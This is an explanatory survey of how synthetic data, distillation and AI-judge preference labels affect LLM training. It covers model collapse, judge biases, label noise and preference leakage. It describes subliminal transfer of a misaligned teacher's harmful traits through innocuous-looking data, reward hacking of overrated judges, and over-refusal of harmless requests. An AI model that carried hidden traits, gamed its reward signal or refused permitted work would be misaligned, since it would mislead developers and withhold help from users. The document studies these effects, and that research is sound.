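### Copying a teacher's style more than its ability

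Models trained on a stronger model's responses pick up its style more readily than its abilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses, as many developers of small open models were doing at the time. Crowdworkers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. On benchmarks, however, the trained models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters often didn't notice.

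Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would take either better base models or an unwieldy amount of data. Developers have since obtained both. The largest training set in the 2023 study had 150 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lambert reports in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples from 2025, has about 10 billion. He describes distillation as a standard way to transfer skills such as maths and coding to smaller models, so the 2023 conclusion now looks too pessimistic.

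A student model can still improve more in style than in ability. The student that Mehri and colleagues trained beat Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model about 50 times its size, on AlpacaEval 2 (44.0% against 39.3%). On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, it scored 35.9% against the larger model's 69.3%, so it probably hadn't matched the larger model's ability.

Training on a weak model's outputs can also make a good model worse. When Mehri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the old Alpaca data, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 22.9% to 10.8%, and its average response on Arena-Hard shrank from 861 to 321 tokens.

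A developer should therefore test student models on problems with checkable answers, including tasks the training data don't cover, and not rely on the overall impressions of people or a judge model. If a student lacks a skill, the simplest remedy is to add examples of it to the training data.

Another remedy addresses a weakness of learning from finished examples. During training the student continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. An early mistake can leave the student working from text unlike its training examples for the rest of the response. If it chooses wrongly at a rate of ε per token on the teacher's text, the total loss over *L* tokens can therefore grow in proportion to ε*L*² instead of ε*L*, so doubling the length could quadruple the loss. Lambert cautions that this result comes from simpler systems and is only an analogy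 for language models.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token of it:

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>teacher</sub> and *p*<sub>student</sub> are the probabilities that the two models gave to the token the student chose, based on the text so far. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher 5%, the score is the logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Training corrects the student's own mistakes, and no person has to write or grade a response. But the teacher's probabilities are the only standard, so the student will also learn the teacher's errors.

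### Narrower data after each round

A developer can also repeat the pipeline, using each new model to produce training data for the next. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each model is trained on the previous one's output, rare material gradually disappears and errors build up, which they call *model collapse*. Suppose 1% of requests concern some unusual topic. A random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of including none on that topic, and a model trained only on such a sample has no way to bring the topic back.

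Later work found that collapse depends largely on throwing away the human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the error stays bounded if each round adds synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Lambert associates collapse mainly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. He thinks developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering strictly.

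Extra rounds are only worth running if they improve the model, so avoiding collapse is not enough. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds with five small open models. In each round, a model wrote new requests and GPT-5 mini supplied verified answers. The researchers added these to all the data collected so far, including the human data, and trained a new model from the same starting point.

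With requests in the style of *Self-Instruct*, the models didn't collapse, but the synthetic data didn't help either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 43.45% on four reasoning benchmarks before training, 44.55% after training on the human data alone, and 43.90% after five rounds of added synthetic data. All five models showed the same pattern, ending up 0.5 to 0.9 points below their scores with the human data alone.

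These averages also hide changes in particular skills. Luo and colleagues broke down the results on grade-school maths problems and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had improved on problems about money, where it was already strong, but had got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. Without outside direction, a model writes more of the problems it already handles well, so each round gives it less practice at the rest. A language model labelled the skills in each problem and no expert checked the labels, so the breakdown is more useful for deciding what to practise than as a precise measurement.

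Their remedy, called KITE, uses the model's failures to identify weak skills and asks for new requests that exercise them. It also changes how the model picks each next token when writing a request. If a token *v* has probability *q*(*v*) and is the *r*(*v*)-th most probable choice, the new probability is

$$q'(v) \propto q(v)\, r(v)^{\alpha}$$

where α controls how strongly the method favours less likely tokens. With α = 1, three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up with 40%, 40% and 20%. This makes unusual requests more common without ruling out the usual ones.

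KITE then has the model answer each new request several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving less weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability. If the answers all agree, the model probably either gets the request right reliably or keeps giving the same wrong answer. If they differ widely, the request is probably too hard. KITE keeps the requests whose answers differ by a moderate amount.

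With KITE, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 45.23%, and all five models scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than with the human data alone. Removing the focus on weak skills brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct down to 43.2%, slightly below its score before any training. In a longer run with a different model, scores kept rising for nine rounds, though by less each round.

The gains are small for such a complex pipeline, and the models weren't improving entirely by themselves, because they had GPT-5 mini's answers. A developer using any repeated pipeline can still easily copy two parts of the study. They can compare every round with a model trained only on the human data, and they can track skills separately, because an average can rise while the weakest skills decline.

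### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher some trait, such as a strong preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers and asked it for its favourite animal. The student named the owl about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

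Teacher models passed on harmful traits in the same way. When a teacher had been trained to behave badly, its student began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. They also found the effect when the training data was code or written-out reasoning.

The effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues didn't observe it when the base models differed. They argue that if the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, training the student to reproduce almost any of the teacher's output pulls its parameters towards the teacher's, which also transfers the trait. They proved a version of this for a single small training step. In their explanation, the numbers contain no information about owls that a model with a different base could pick up.

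This matters most when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base. A quality filter offers little protection because the individual examples contain nothing wrong. Using a teacher with a different base model is safer, and the developer can also test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using its output. To detect a trait that has already passed to the student, the developer has to test the student's behaviour on subjects absent from the training data and compare it with a student that learned from a different teacher.

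The condition also limits how far the result applies. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.1-8B learned from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The two belong to the same family but have different base models, so this effect probably wouldn't occur, though the student could still learn any bias visible in the responses.

### What examples leave out

A student model given enough instruction data learns the format of a conversation and what it means to follow a request. The Japanese results suggest that it draws mostly on its earlier training for facts.

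An ordinary example shows only one of the responses the teacher could have given, so the student can't learn from it which of two acceptable responses people would choose. A two-line answer to a question about headaches and a page of possible causes could both be correct. If the teacher usually writes a page, the student will too, whether or not people want one.

Preference labels add a comparison between better and worse responses, which instruction data lacks. After training a student on the million SynthQuestions examples, Zhu and colleagues took 100,000 requests, collected five responses to each and used DPO to train the student to favour the best over the worst. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, not corrected for length, rose from 19.2% to 33.8%, and its score on Arena-Hard rose from 15.4% to 24.8%. Some of the gain may have come from training on responses written by a larger model, rather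 than from the comparisons. A reward model, not a person, also judged the responses, so the result is better evidence that comparisons help than that the student moved closer to what people want.

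## Replacing human preference labels with model labels

A model can act as a judge and choose between responses, which provides the comparisons that instruction data lack. The developer can then train on those choices as if a person had made them.

### From two responses to a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use an ordinary language model as the judge. The prompt opens with instructions. These may be just a question about which response is better, guidelines like those that human raters receive or, as in *Constitutional AI*, a written principle. The request and two numbered responses follow. The developer first asks the judge to explain which response is better, then adds the explanation to the prompt and asks for its choice, "1" or "2". Asking for an explanation consistently brought the judge's choices closer to people's. Longer guidelines and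 worked examples helped only on some tasks.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to 100%. This shows how close the choice was, which a written answer would not. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position, so the developer swaps the two responses, runs the judge again and averages the results.

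Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A gives three short steps, and response B gives the same steps with a long introduction. All the probabilities in this example are invented:

| Order shown | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Preference for A after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.72 | 0.18 | 80% |
| B first | 0.54 | 0.36 | 40% |
| Average | | | 60% |

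The judge picked whichever response came first. A developer who had shown it only one order would have recorded either a clear win for A or a narrow win for B, depending on the order. Averaging the two results gives a mild preference for A. Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for length or a confident tone, because a response has the same length and tone in either position.

The reward model then learns from the 60% instead of a plain "A wins". If *d* is the reward for A minus the reward for B, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, this pair adds the penalty

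$$-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The penalty is smallest when σ(*d*) is 0.6, which happens when the difference *d* between the two rewards is about 0.41. With the label "A wins", the penalty would keep shrinking as the difference grew, so training would keep pushing the rewards further apart. Keeping the probabilities prevents an uncertain label from counting as much as a certain one. The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

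The reward model learns from responses that the language model wrote before this training, so it becomes less reliable as the language model changes. Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, having the judge score each new response from 1 to 10 instead. They averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1 to get the reward. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, for example, the average is 7.5 before rescaling. This method avoids an outdated reward model, but the judge has to run throughout training.

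### Early comparisons with human labels

Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could recognise the better of two responses. They used 438 pairs, about half of them new and deliberately difficult, mostly concerning subtle harms. Language models that reasoned before choosing were almost as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that language models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the reward models.

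The training method had two stages. In the first, the researchers took a model that people had trained only to be helpful and had it answer harmful requests, criticise its answers using the principles and rewrite them. They then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, they used model-made preference labels for reinforcement learning. In comparisons, crowdworkers judged the finished models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels.

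This comparison changed more than the source of the labels. The models trained on human labels had no critique stage, and they were trained to a different standard from the one used in the final test. The people who made their training labels had rewarded evasion, whereas the crowdworkers in the test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The result is good evidence that the whole method worked, but it doesn't show that a model labels harm better than people who follow the same instructions.

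Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They took pairs that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's, then used each to train a copy of the same much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. People ranked the results:

| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
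| Model labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Model labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

Neither figure in the last row differs significantly from 50%. Both trained models wrote longer responses than the starting model, which may have swayed the raters, but both still beat it after a correction for length.

People rated the harmlessness of each response separately. They judged 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on model labels. This measure doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused every request could score 100%.

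Lee and colleagues also tried a dataset based on Reddit users' votes, where neither human nor model labels brought a meaningful improvement once they corrected for length. A tie between the two kinds of label means little unless both models also improve on the starting point, because both sets of labels may be useless.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) extended model labelling to general chat in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*. They collected about 64,000 requests and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These scores yielded about 340,000 preference pairs.

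Preferences derived from scores can differ from direct choices. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that the scores for a pair conflicted with a direct ranking in 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. Cui and colleagues tried to limit such inconsistency by having GPT-4 score all four responses together against a written scale.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain was on the three datasets that had contributed labels. On the fourth, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model seems to have learned from the human labels mainly about the tastes of the people who made them, or about those particular tasks.

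Cui and colleagues used the reward model trained on both kinds of data to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and compared it with older OpenAI models on three benchmarks. They then checked the model judges against three students on 266 pairs, leaving out pairs on which all three students disagreed. These are the trained model's win rates according to each judge:

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
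|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Majority of three people | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average is close to the human one only because its errors offset each other. GPT-4 was 11 points below people on Evol-Instruct and almost 15 above them on UltraChat. The study shows that model labels can improve a chat model, but it can't show that they are as good as human labels, because it didn't include a version trained only on human labels.

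In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) labelled most of their data without a judge. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt would usually give the better answer. Five combinations of model and prompt, using models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, answered each request, and the researchers labelled pairs of answers according to the assumed order. Because the assumption was often wrong, they discarded pairs in which the supposedly better answer was evasive or suspiciously short, as well as pairs that contradicted a second reward model trained on answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. This left 13,000 pairs.

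The resulting reward model reached about 90% of the accuracy of one trained fully on human labels. That figure overstates how close the two models are, because guessing is right half the time. If the human-trained model were right on 72% of pairs, the resulting model would be right on about 65%, losing a third of the advantage over guessing. The finished chat model beat larger open models in about 75% of comparisons, but GPT-4 judged them and they covered only 80 questions.

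### How much the preference step adds

Some of the improvement credited to model-made preferences came from using a stronger model. In many open pipelines, GPT-3.5 wrote the training responses and the much stronger GPT-4 labelled the preferences. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested what happened when the model that wrote the responses (the teacher) was as strong as the one that labelled the preferences (the critic).

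With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, the preference step often raised win rates by more than 10 points. But training directly on GPT-4's responses, without any preference labels, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the preference step added little or nothing. Claude gave similar results. The critic also judged the finished models, using the same prompt as for the labels. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, so their failure to win is stronger evidence than it would be with an independent judge.

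Sharma and colleagues suggest that preference training is limited by the quality of the responses in the pairs. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, they set the teacher's typical response near the 80th percentile and the student's near the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from perfectly labelled pairs of the student's own responses, because those pairs contained few responses as good as the teacher's.

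This raises a question about the 71% win rate over the starting model, but it doesn't undermine the tie that Lee and colleagues found, since both of their trained models started from that same model. The starting model had learned to summarise from Reddit users' own summaries, and people preferred the model trained on model labels to those summaries 79% of the time. A better teacher might therefore have closed much of the gap without any preference labels. But a stronger critic is not the whole explanation, because people still preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time when a model the same size as the student did the labelling.

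Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying their finding to human labels. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, so their preferences can add something their demonstrations lack. For a language model, comparing two long answers may cost more than writing one. A developer with access to a strong model should therefore train on its responses first, and pay for preference labels only if they improve the results further.

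Later work shows that preference pairs can help even when no strong model is involved. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) revived the idea of using model size as the label, training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trained model matched Tülu 3, a leading open model with the same starting point, on a set of 11 benchmarks. Training Tülu 3 had required about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels.

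The proposed explanation is that the model learns from the difference between two responses, even if it could already write something better than either. In a toy experiment, a model that normally used about six bold headings per response learned to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, and ended up using 81. Imitating the three-heading responses instead reduced its average to 4.4.

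The same mechanism could make a judge's bias worse. If the winners in a dataset are consistently a little longer or more flattering than the losers, training may make the model's responses much longer or more flattering than any in the data. Benchmarks with fixed answers would miss much of this, and the match with Tülu 3 was measured on benchmarks, not by human judges.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

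Recent studies have mixed results, and the human evaluations among them are small. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares models trained on 50,000 original human labels with models trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Which labels worked better depended on the training method. With IPO, a relative of DPO, people preferred the model trained on the probe's labels 76.2% of the time. With DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels did worse than the one trained on human labels, though it clearly beat one trained on random labels.

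People and model judges also use ties differently. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred a trained model to its starting point in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting point in 13.3%. The majority of human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the starting point in 8.7%. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of comparisons according to the model judges and 85% according to the people. The raters were not experts, but they and the judges seem to have largely agreed on which model was better.

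Prompted judges do worse when the preference is a matter of taste that nobody has spelled out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studies where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was the weakest judge before training. After DPO on human comparisons, it was significantly better than the leading models that were only prompted. The gain was larger for advertisements without a label, where the model has to work out how the placement affects the reader. The human comparisons evidently contained information that was missing from even strong models' prompted judgments.

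Mistakes also cluster in the harder pairs. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used summaries and assistant dialogue, as Lee and colleagues had. The model labelled easy pairs well but often got finer distinctions wrong. When the researchers trained a reward model on these labels, the wrong labels were concentrated in pairs where the reward model scored the two responses similarly or gave the higher score to the response the label had rejected. Those difficult pairs may matter most to a developer adapting a model to a special task.

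Sometimes the request itself is the problem. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, used a reward model to score two responses from a student model to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback requests. If either score was too low, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote the request, and the student answered again. The reward model then assigned the final preference labels. This raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama-3-8B student from 11.9% to 18.8%, whereas discarding weak examples lowered it to 9.0%. Human raters found that 88.4% of the rewritten requests kept their original purpose. The higher win rate doesn't show that the reward model's labels were right, because better requests could have raised it even if the rate of labelling errors stayed the same.

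### Labels that someone can check

When a model judge's label looks wrong, a developer usually has little to examine. The judge may give a reason, but running it again only produces another verdict. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) break the decision into parts and store each one.

A language model answers fixed questions about the request, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and about each response, such as whether it is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts, from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance, and the response with the better verdict wins. In one case, a user asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The first response discussed them and the second declined. The model labelled the topic harmless and the second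 response a refusal, so the first won. The answers are recorded, so anyone who disagrees with the result can see whether they dispute the topic label, the refusal label or the rule.

The researchers could reproduce all 465 training labels from these records without running the language model again. They also proved that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same answers. Neither check shows that the answers are correct. On 200 requests that six people had annotated, the model gave no usable answers for eight, all of them among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm. It also marked 43 requests as asking for step-by-step instructions, contrary to the human reference. Nobody checked the model's answers about the responses against human judgement.

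For comparison, Lyu and Rahmani had the same language model act as an ordinary judge, and it reversed 93 of 443 labels. They trained the same student five times on each set of labels. With the judge's labels, the student refused 45.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 40.5% with the rule-based labels. It refused about 85% of toxic requests with either set. The comparison may have favoured the rule-based system, which had selected the pairs, and fewer refusals don't guarantee useful answers. Still, changing a fifth of the labels affected how often the student refused harmless requests and had almost no effect on how often it refused toxic ones, a difference that a single overall score could easily hide.

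### What an equal win rate leaves out

The best evidence that model labels can equal human ones is for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue, where Lee and colleagues used the same response pairs and student model for both kinds of label and had people judge the results. For harmlessness, two studies found model labels better than human ones, but one changed other parts of the training and the other didn't count needless refusals. For general chat, UltraFeedback shows an improvement from model labels, but doesn't show that they equal human ones. Prompted judges fell short on advertising, as GPT-4o did on video preferences. None of these studies shows that model labels equal human ones in specialist work such as medicine or law, where raters would need expertise.

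Even a perfect tie is almost no evidence about rare harms. Suppose two models are equally good except that one gives dangerous advice on 1 request in 500, and always loses those comparisons. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.9%. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, too large to detect that drop. UltraFeedback added no conversations specifically about safety, and warns that models trained on its data could still produce toxic or unethical responses.

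A tie can also hide a disagreement between groups of users. If 90% of users prefer the model trained on model labels 52% of the time, and the other 10% prefer it only 32% of the time, the overall win rate is 50%, even though the smaller group prefers the model trained on human labels by about two to one. Majority voting makes this worse because it removes the minority's verdicts before anyone calculates the win rate. Human labels have the same weakness if the raters all come from a similar background, like the students who checked UltraFeedback.

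Finally, a win rate from a model judge can hide errors that the judge shares with the labelling model, and a judge from another company doesn't always help. In the UltraFeedback check, Claude 3 Sonnet's average was further from the human verdict than GPT-4's, and it erred in the same direction on all three benchmarks. Questions with known answers are a better safeguard. When Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the answers to the reasoning questions, the results closely matched the human verdicts and suggested that GPT-4 had underrated the trained model.

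## How much of the human signal is lost

When an AI judge disagrees with people on one pair in five, the effect on the trained model depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random. Extra labels may be enough to make up for random mistakes, but the model may learn a false rule from systematic ones that extra labels will never remove. The random case is simpler because a short calculation gives the number of extra labels needed.

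### The cost of random error

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability *p*, and a judge copies their choice but flips it with probability *e*, whatever the pair. A label then favours A if people choose A and the judge leaves the choice alone, or if people choose B and the judge flips it:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

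$$p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipped labels shrink the preferred response's margin over 50%, but they don't change which response is ahead as long as the flip rate *e* is below 50%. If people prefer A 70% of the time and the judge flips 20% of the labels, 62% of the labels favour A, so its margin falls from 20 points to 12.

A smaller margin takes more labels to distinguish from chance. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a margin that is 1 − 2*e* times as large takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels to detect. In the example, putting A's share two standard errors above one half takes about 25 labels without flips and about 69 with them.

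| Labels flipped | Margin that remains | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a corrected version of DPO, under simplifying assumptions. If *L* is the usual DPO penalty for a label and *L*<sub>reversed</sub> is the penalty for the opposite label, their corrected penalty is

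$$\frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected penalty is 1.33*L* − 0.33*L*<sub>reversed</sub>. Its average over many flips equals the penalty that correct labels would have produced. The developer needs an estimate of *e* to apply the correction, and still has to collect the extra labels.

At Lambert's prices, one human label costs at least as much as 100 model labels. A model judge that is wrong 45% of the time, with purely random errors, would need 100 labels to match one error-free human label, so up to that error rate it would cost no more than human labeling. If judges made only random errors, replacing human raters would almost always save money.

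### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers have tested this by training reward models on data with some labels flipped at random. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), the models kept most of their accuracy until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, but their confidence fell towards 50% as more labels were flipped. The formula predicts both results, because flips shrink the margin without changing which response is ahead.

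Language models have been less consistently robust to flipped labels. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model's responses on a planning task beat a larger model's 47.7% of the time before preference training. After training with DPO, they won 83.0% of the time with 10% of the labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. Training with 30% of the labels flipped therefore still produced most of the gain seen with 10%.

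The losses were larger in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), where accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. Guessing gives 50%, so the flips removed about 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method got worse on safety preferences as flips rose to 30%, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to them. The proposed reason is that DPO directly follows the direction of each label.

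All of these experiments flipped labels regardless of content, which is the mildest kind of error. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depended on the pair. DPO and the related method SimPO lost performance quickly, and methods designed for noisy labels were only moderately resistant. This is plausible because a correction that assumes one flip rate will be too weak for some pairs and too strong for others.

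### Same agreement, different losses

Two judges can each agree with people on 80% of items but lose different amounts of the human signal, so the agreement rate alone doesn't measure the loss. If judge A errs at random, a developer can collect nine independent labels for each item and take the majority, which is right about 98% of the time. If judge B always errs on the same fifth of the items, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, however many labels the developer collects.

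Developers seldom buy nine labels per pair. They rely on training to average over many similar pairs, so judge B's mistakes do more harm when they have something in common. If they all concern tax questions, for example, the trained model can learn the wrong rule about tax, whereas mistakes scattered over unrelated items give it no general rule to learn.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested this difference in 814 training runs. They taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5.

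One artificial grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule unrelated to their content. After the model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, because the model had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of the model's wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

A judge's mistakes about a whole category did spread to other questions in that category. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name 187 other capitals of this kind, and afterwards it refused to name 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it still had most of this knowledge.

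To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve about former states. When they accepted all twelve answers, Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about unseen capitals. When they rejected all twelve, it refused 90%. The twelve verdicts cover 1.6% of the 750 training questions, so changing them could shift the grader's overall agreement with the truth by at most 1.6 percentage points.

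Strictness alone also did some damage. The researchers added random rejections to a correct answer key until Llama said "I don't know" as often as it did under the strict judges. Llama then refused 50% of the former-state capitals, compared with 89–98% under the judges. The models withheld about the same total number of known answers in both cases, so a developer watching only overall accuracy and refusal rates would have missed the difference.

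Adding judges didn't help either, because judges from different laboratories flagged the same answers as doubtful. A majority vote of five still removed 85% of the category for one model and 95% for the other. The experiment covers only small models and short factual questions, but it closely reproduces judge B.

### Position, length and family resemblance

AI judges have several known biases, some much easier to neutralise than others. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists biases towards responses in certain positions, long answers and the judge's own output.

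Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because the developer controls the order. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 20% of pairs and is right in the rest. If the developer always shows the older model's response first, the older model gains an unfair advantage. If the order is random, the judge is right by chance in half of those 20%. The bias then becomes a 10% random error, which the developer can offset by collecting 1.6 times as many labels.

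Changing the order of the answers does not reduce a grader's preference for length. In Yue and Vance's experiments, graders that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. With one such grader, Llama's answers on one dataset doubled in length. Llama also correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong, so the bias happened to help there. The increase in length is still a concern because a model can apply a learned preference for length to any question.

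Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model's own response may actually be better. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a ranking judged by GPT-4 with one based on human votes. GPT-4 placed one position higher in the ranking it had judged, and three Vicuna models, which the paper classes as GPT-4's students, placed 1.33 positions higher on average. With only four models, these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

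The Vicuna result is an example of *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests and trained a separate student on each set of answers. All three models then judged the students against one another.

Their score measures how far a student's win rate from its related judge exceeds the average from both judges. If GPT-4o gives its own student 62% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the excess is 12 points, or 24% of the average. The researchers average this percentage over the two students. These are the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, with different judges:

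| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same company, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect was not universal. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another, while every pair that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%. The score also doesn't show which of the two judges is biased, because if there are no ties, a single biased judge is enough to raise the figure for both students.

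Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of responses that people had already judged, in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other response than when they had preferred the trained model's. Its errors therefore tended to favor the model trained on its outputs, though some of the gap could reflect other preferences, such as one for longer answers.

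Leakage seems to happen mainly through style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could barely recognise their students' writing when asked, so they were probably not favouring it knowingly. Leakage therefore differs from the hidden traits that number sequences can pass on, which rewriting the style would not remove.

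Leakage also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student imitated full responses and 5.2% when DPO trained it on the related model's preference labels. Using a model only to choose between responses therefore carries less risk of leakage than using it to write them.

### Reward models and human stories

A judge's preference for model-written text can matter even when the judge is unrelated to the generator. For *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 1,133 tests, each with a premise, one preferred story and three rejected ones. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, chose correctly 66.3% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and four of the eight specialised reward models scored below that.

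Existing models did markedly worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by models than when all four stories were by models. Training a writing model on rewards from these models could push it away from the prose that readers like. But this comparison may exaggerate the gap. When all four stories were by models, a panel of language models usually proposed the ranking before people checked it, so the final answers may already lean towards the models' rankings.

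The weakness isn't inherent in reward models. Xia and colleagues trained one from Qwen3-8B on about 100,000 story pairs, many of them based on human writing, and its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 75.0%. In some of the training pairs the human-written story always won, so the model could have improved on the human-written tests by recognising human prose. But according to human rankings, it also did better than the other reward models at picking the best of 16 stories all written by the same language model, where that shortcut wouldn't have helped.

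### Why training enlarges small errors

A judge's error rate can rise during training, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly because the judge overrates them. This can happen even if the model being trained doesn't intend to deceive, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

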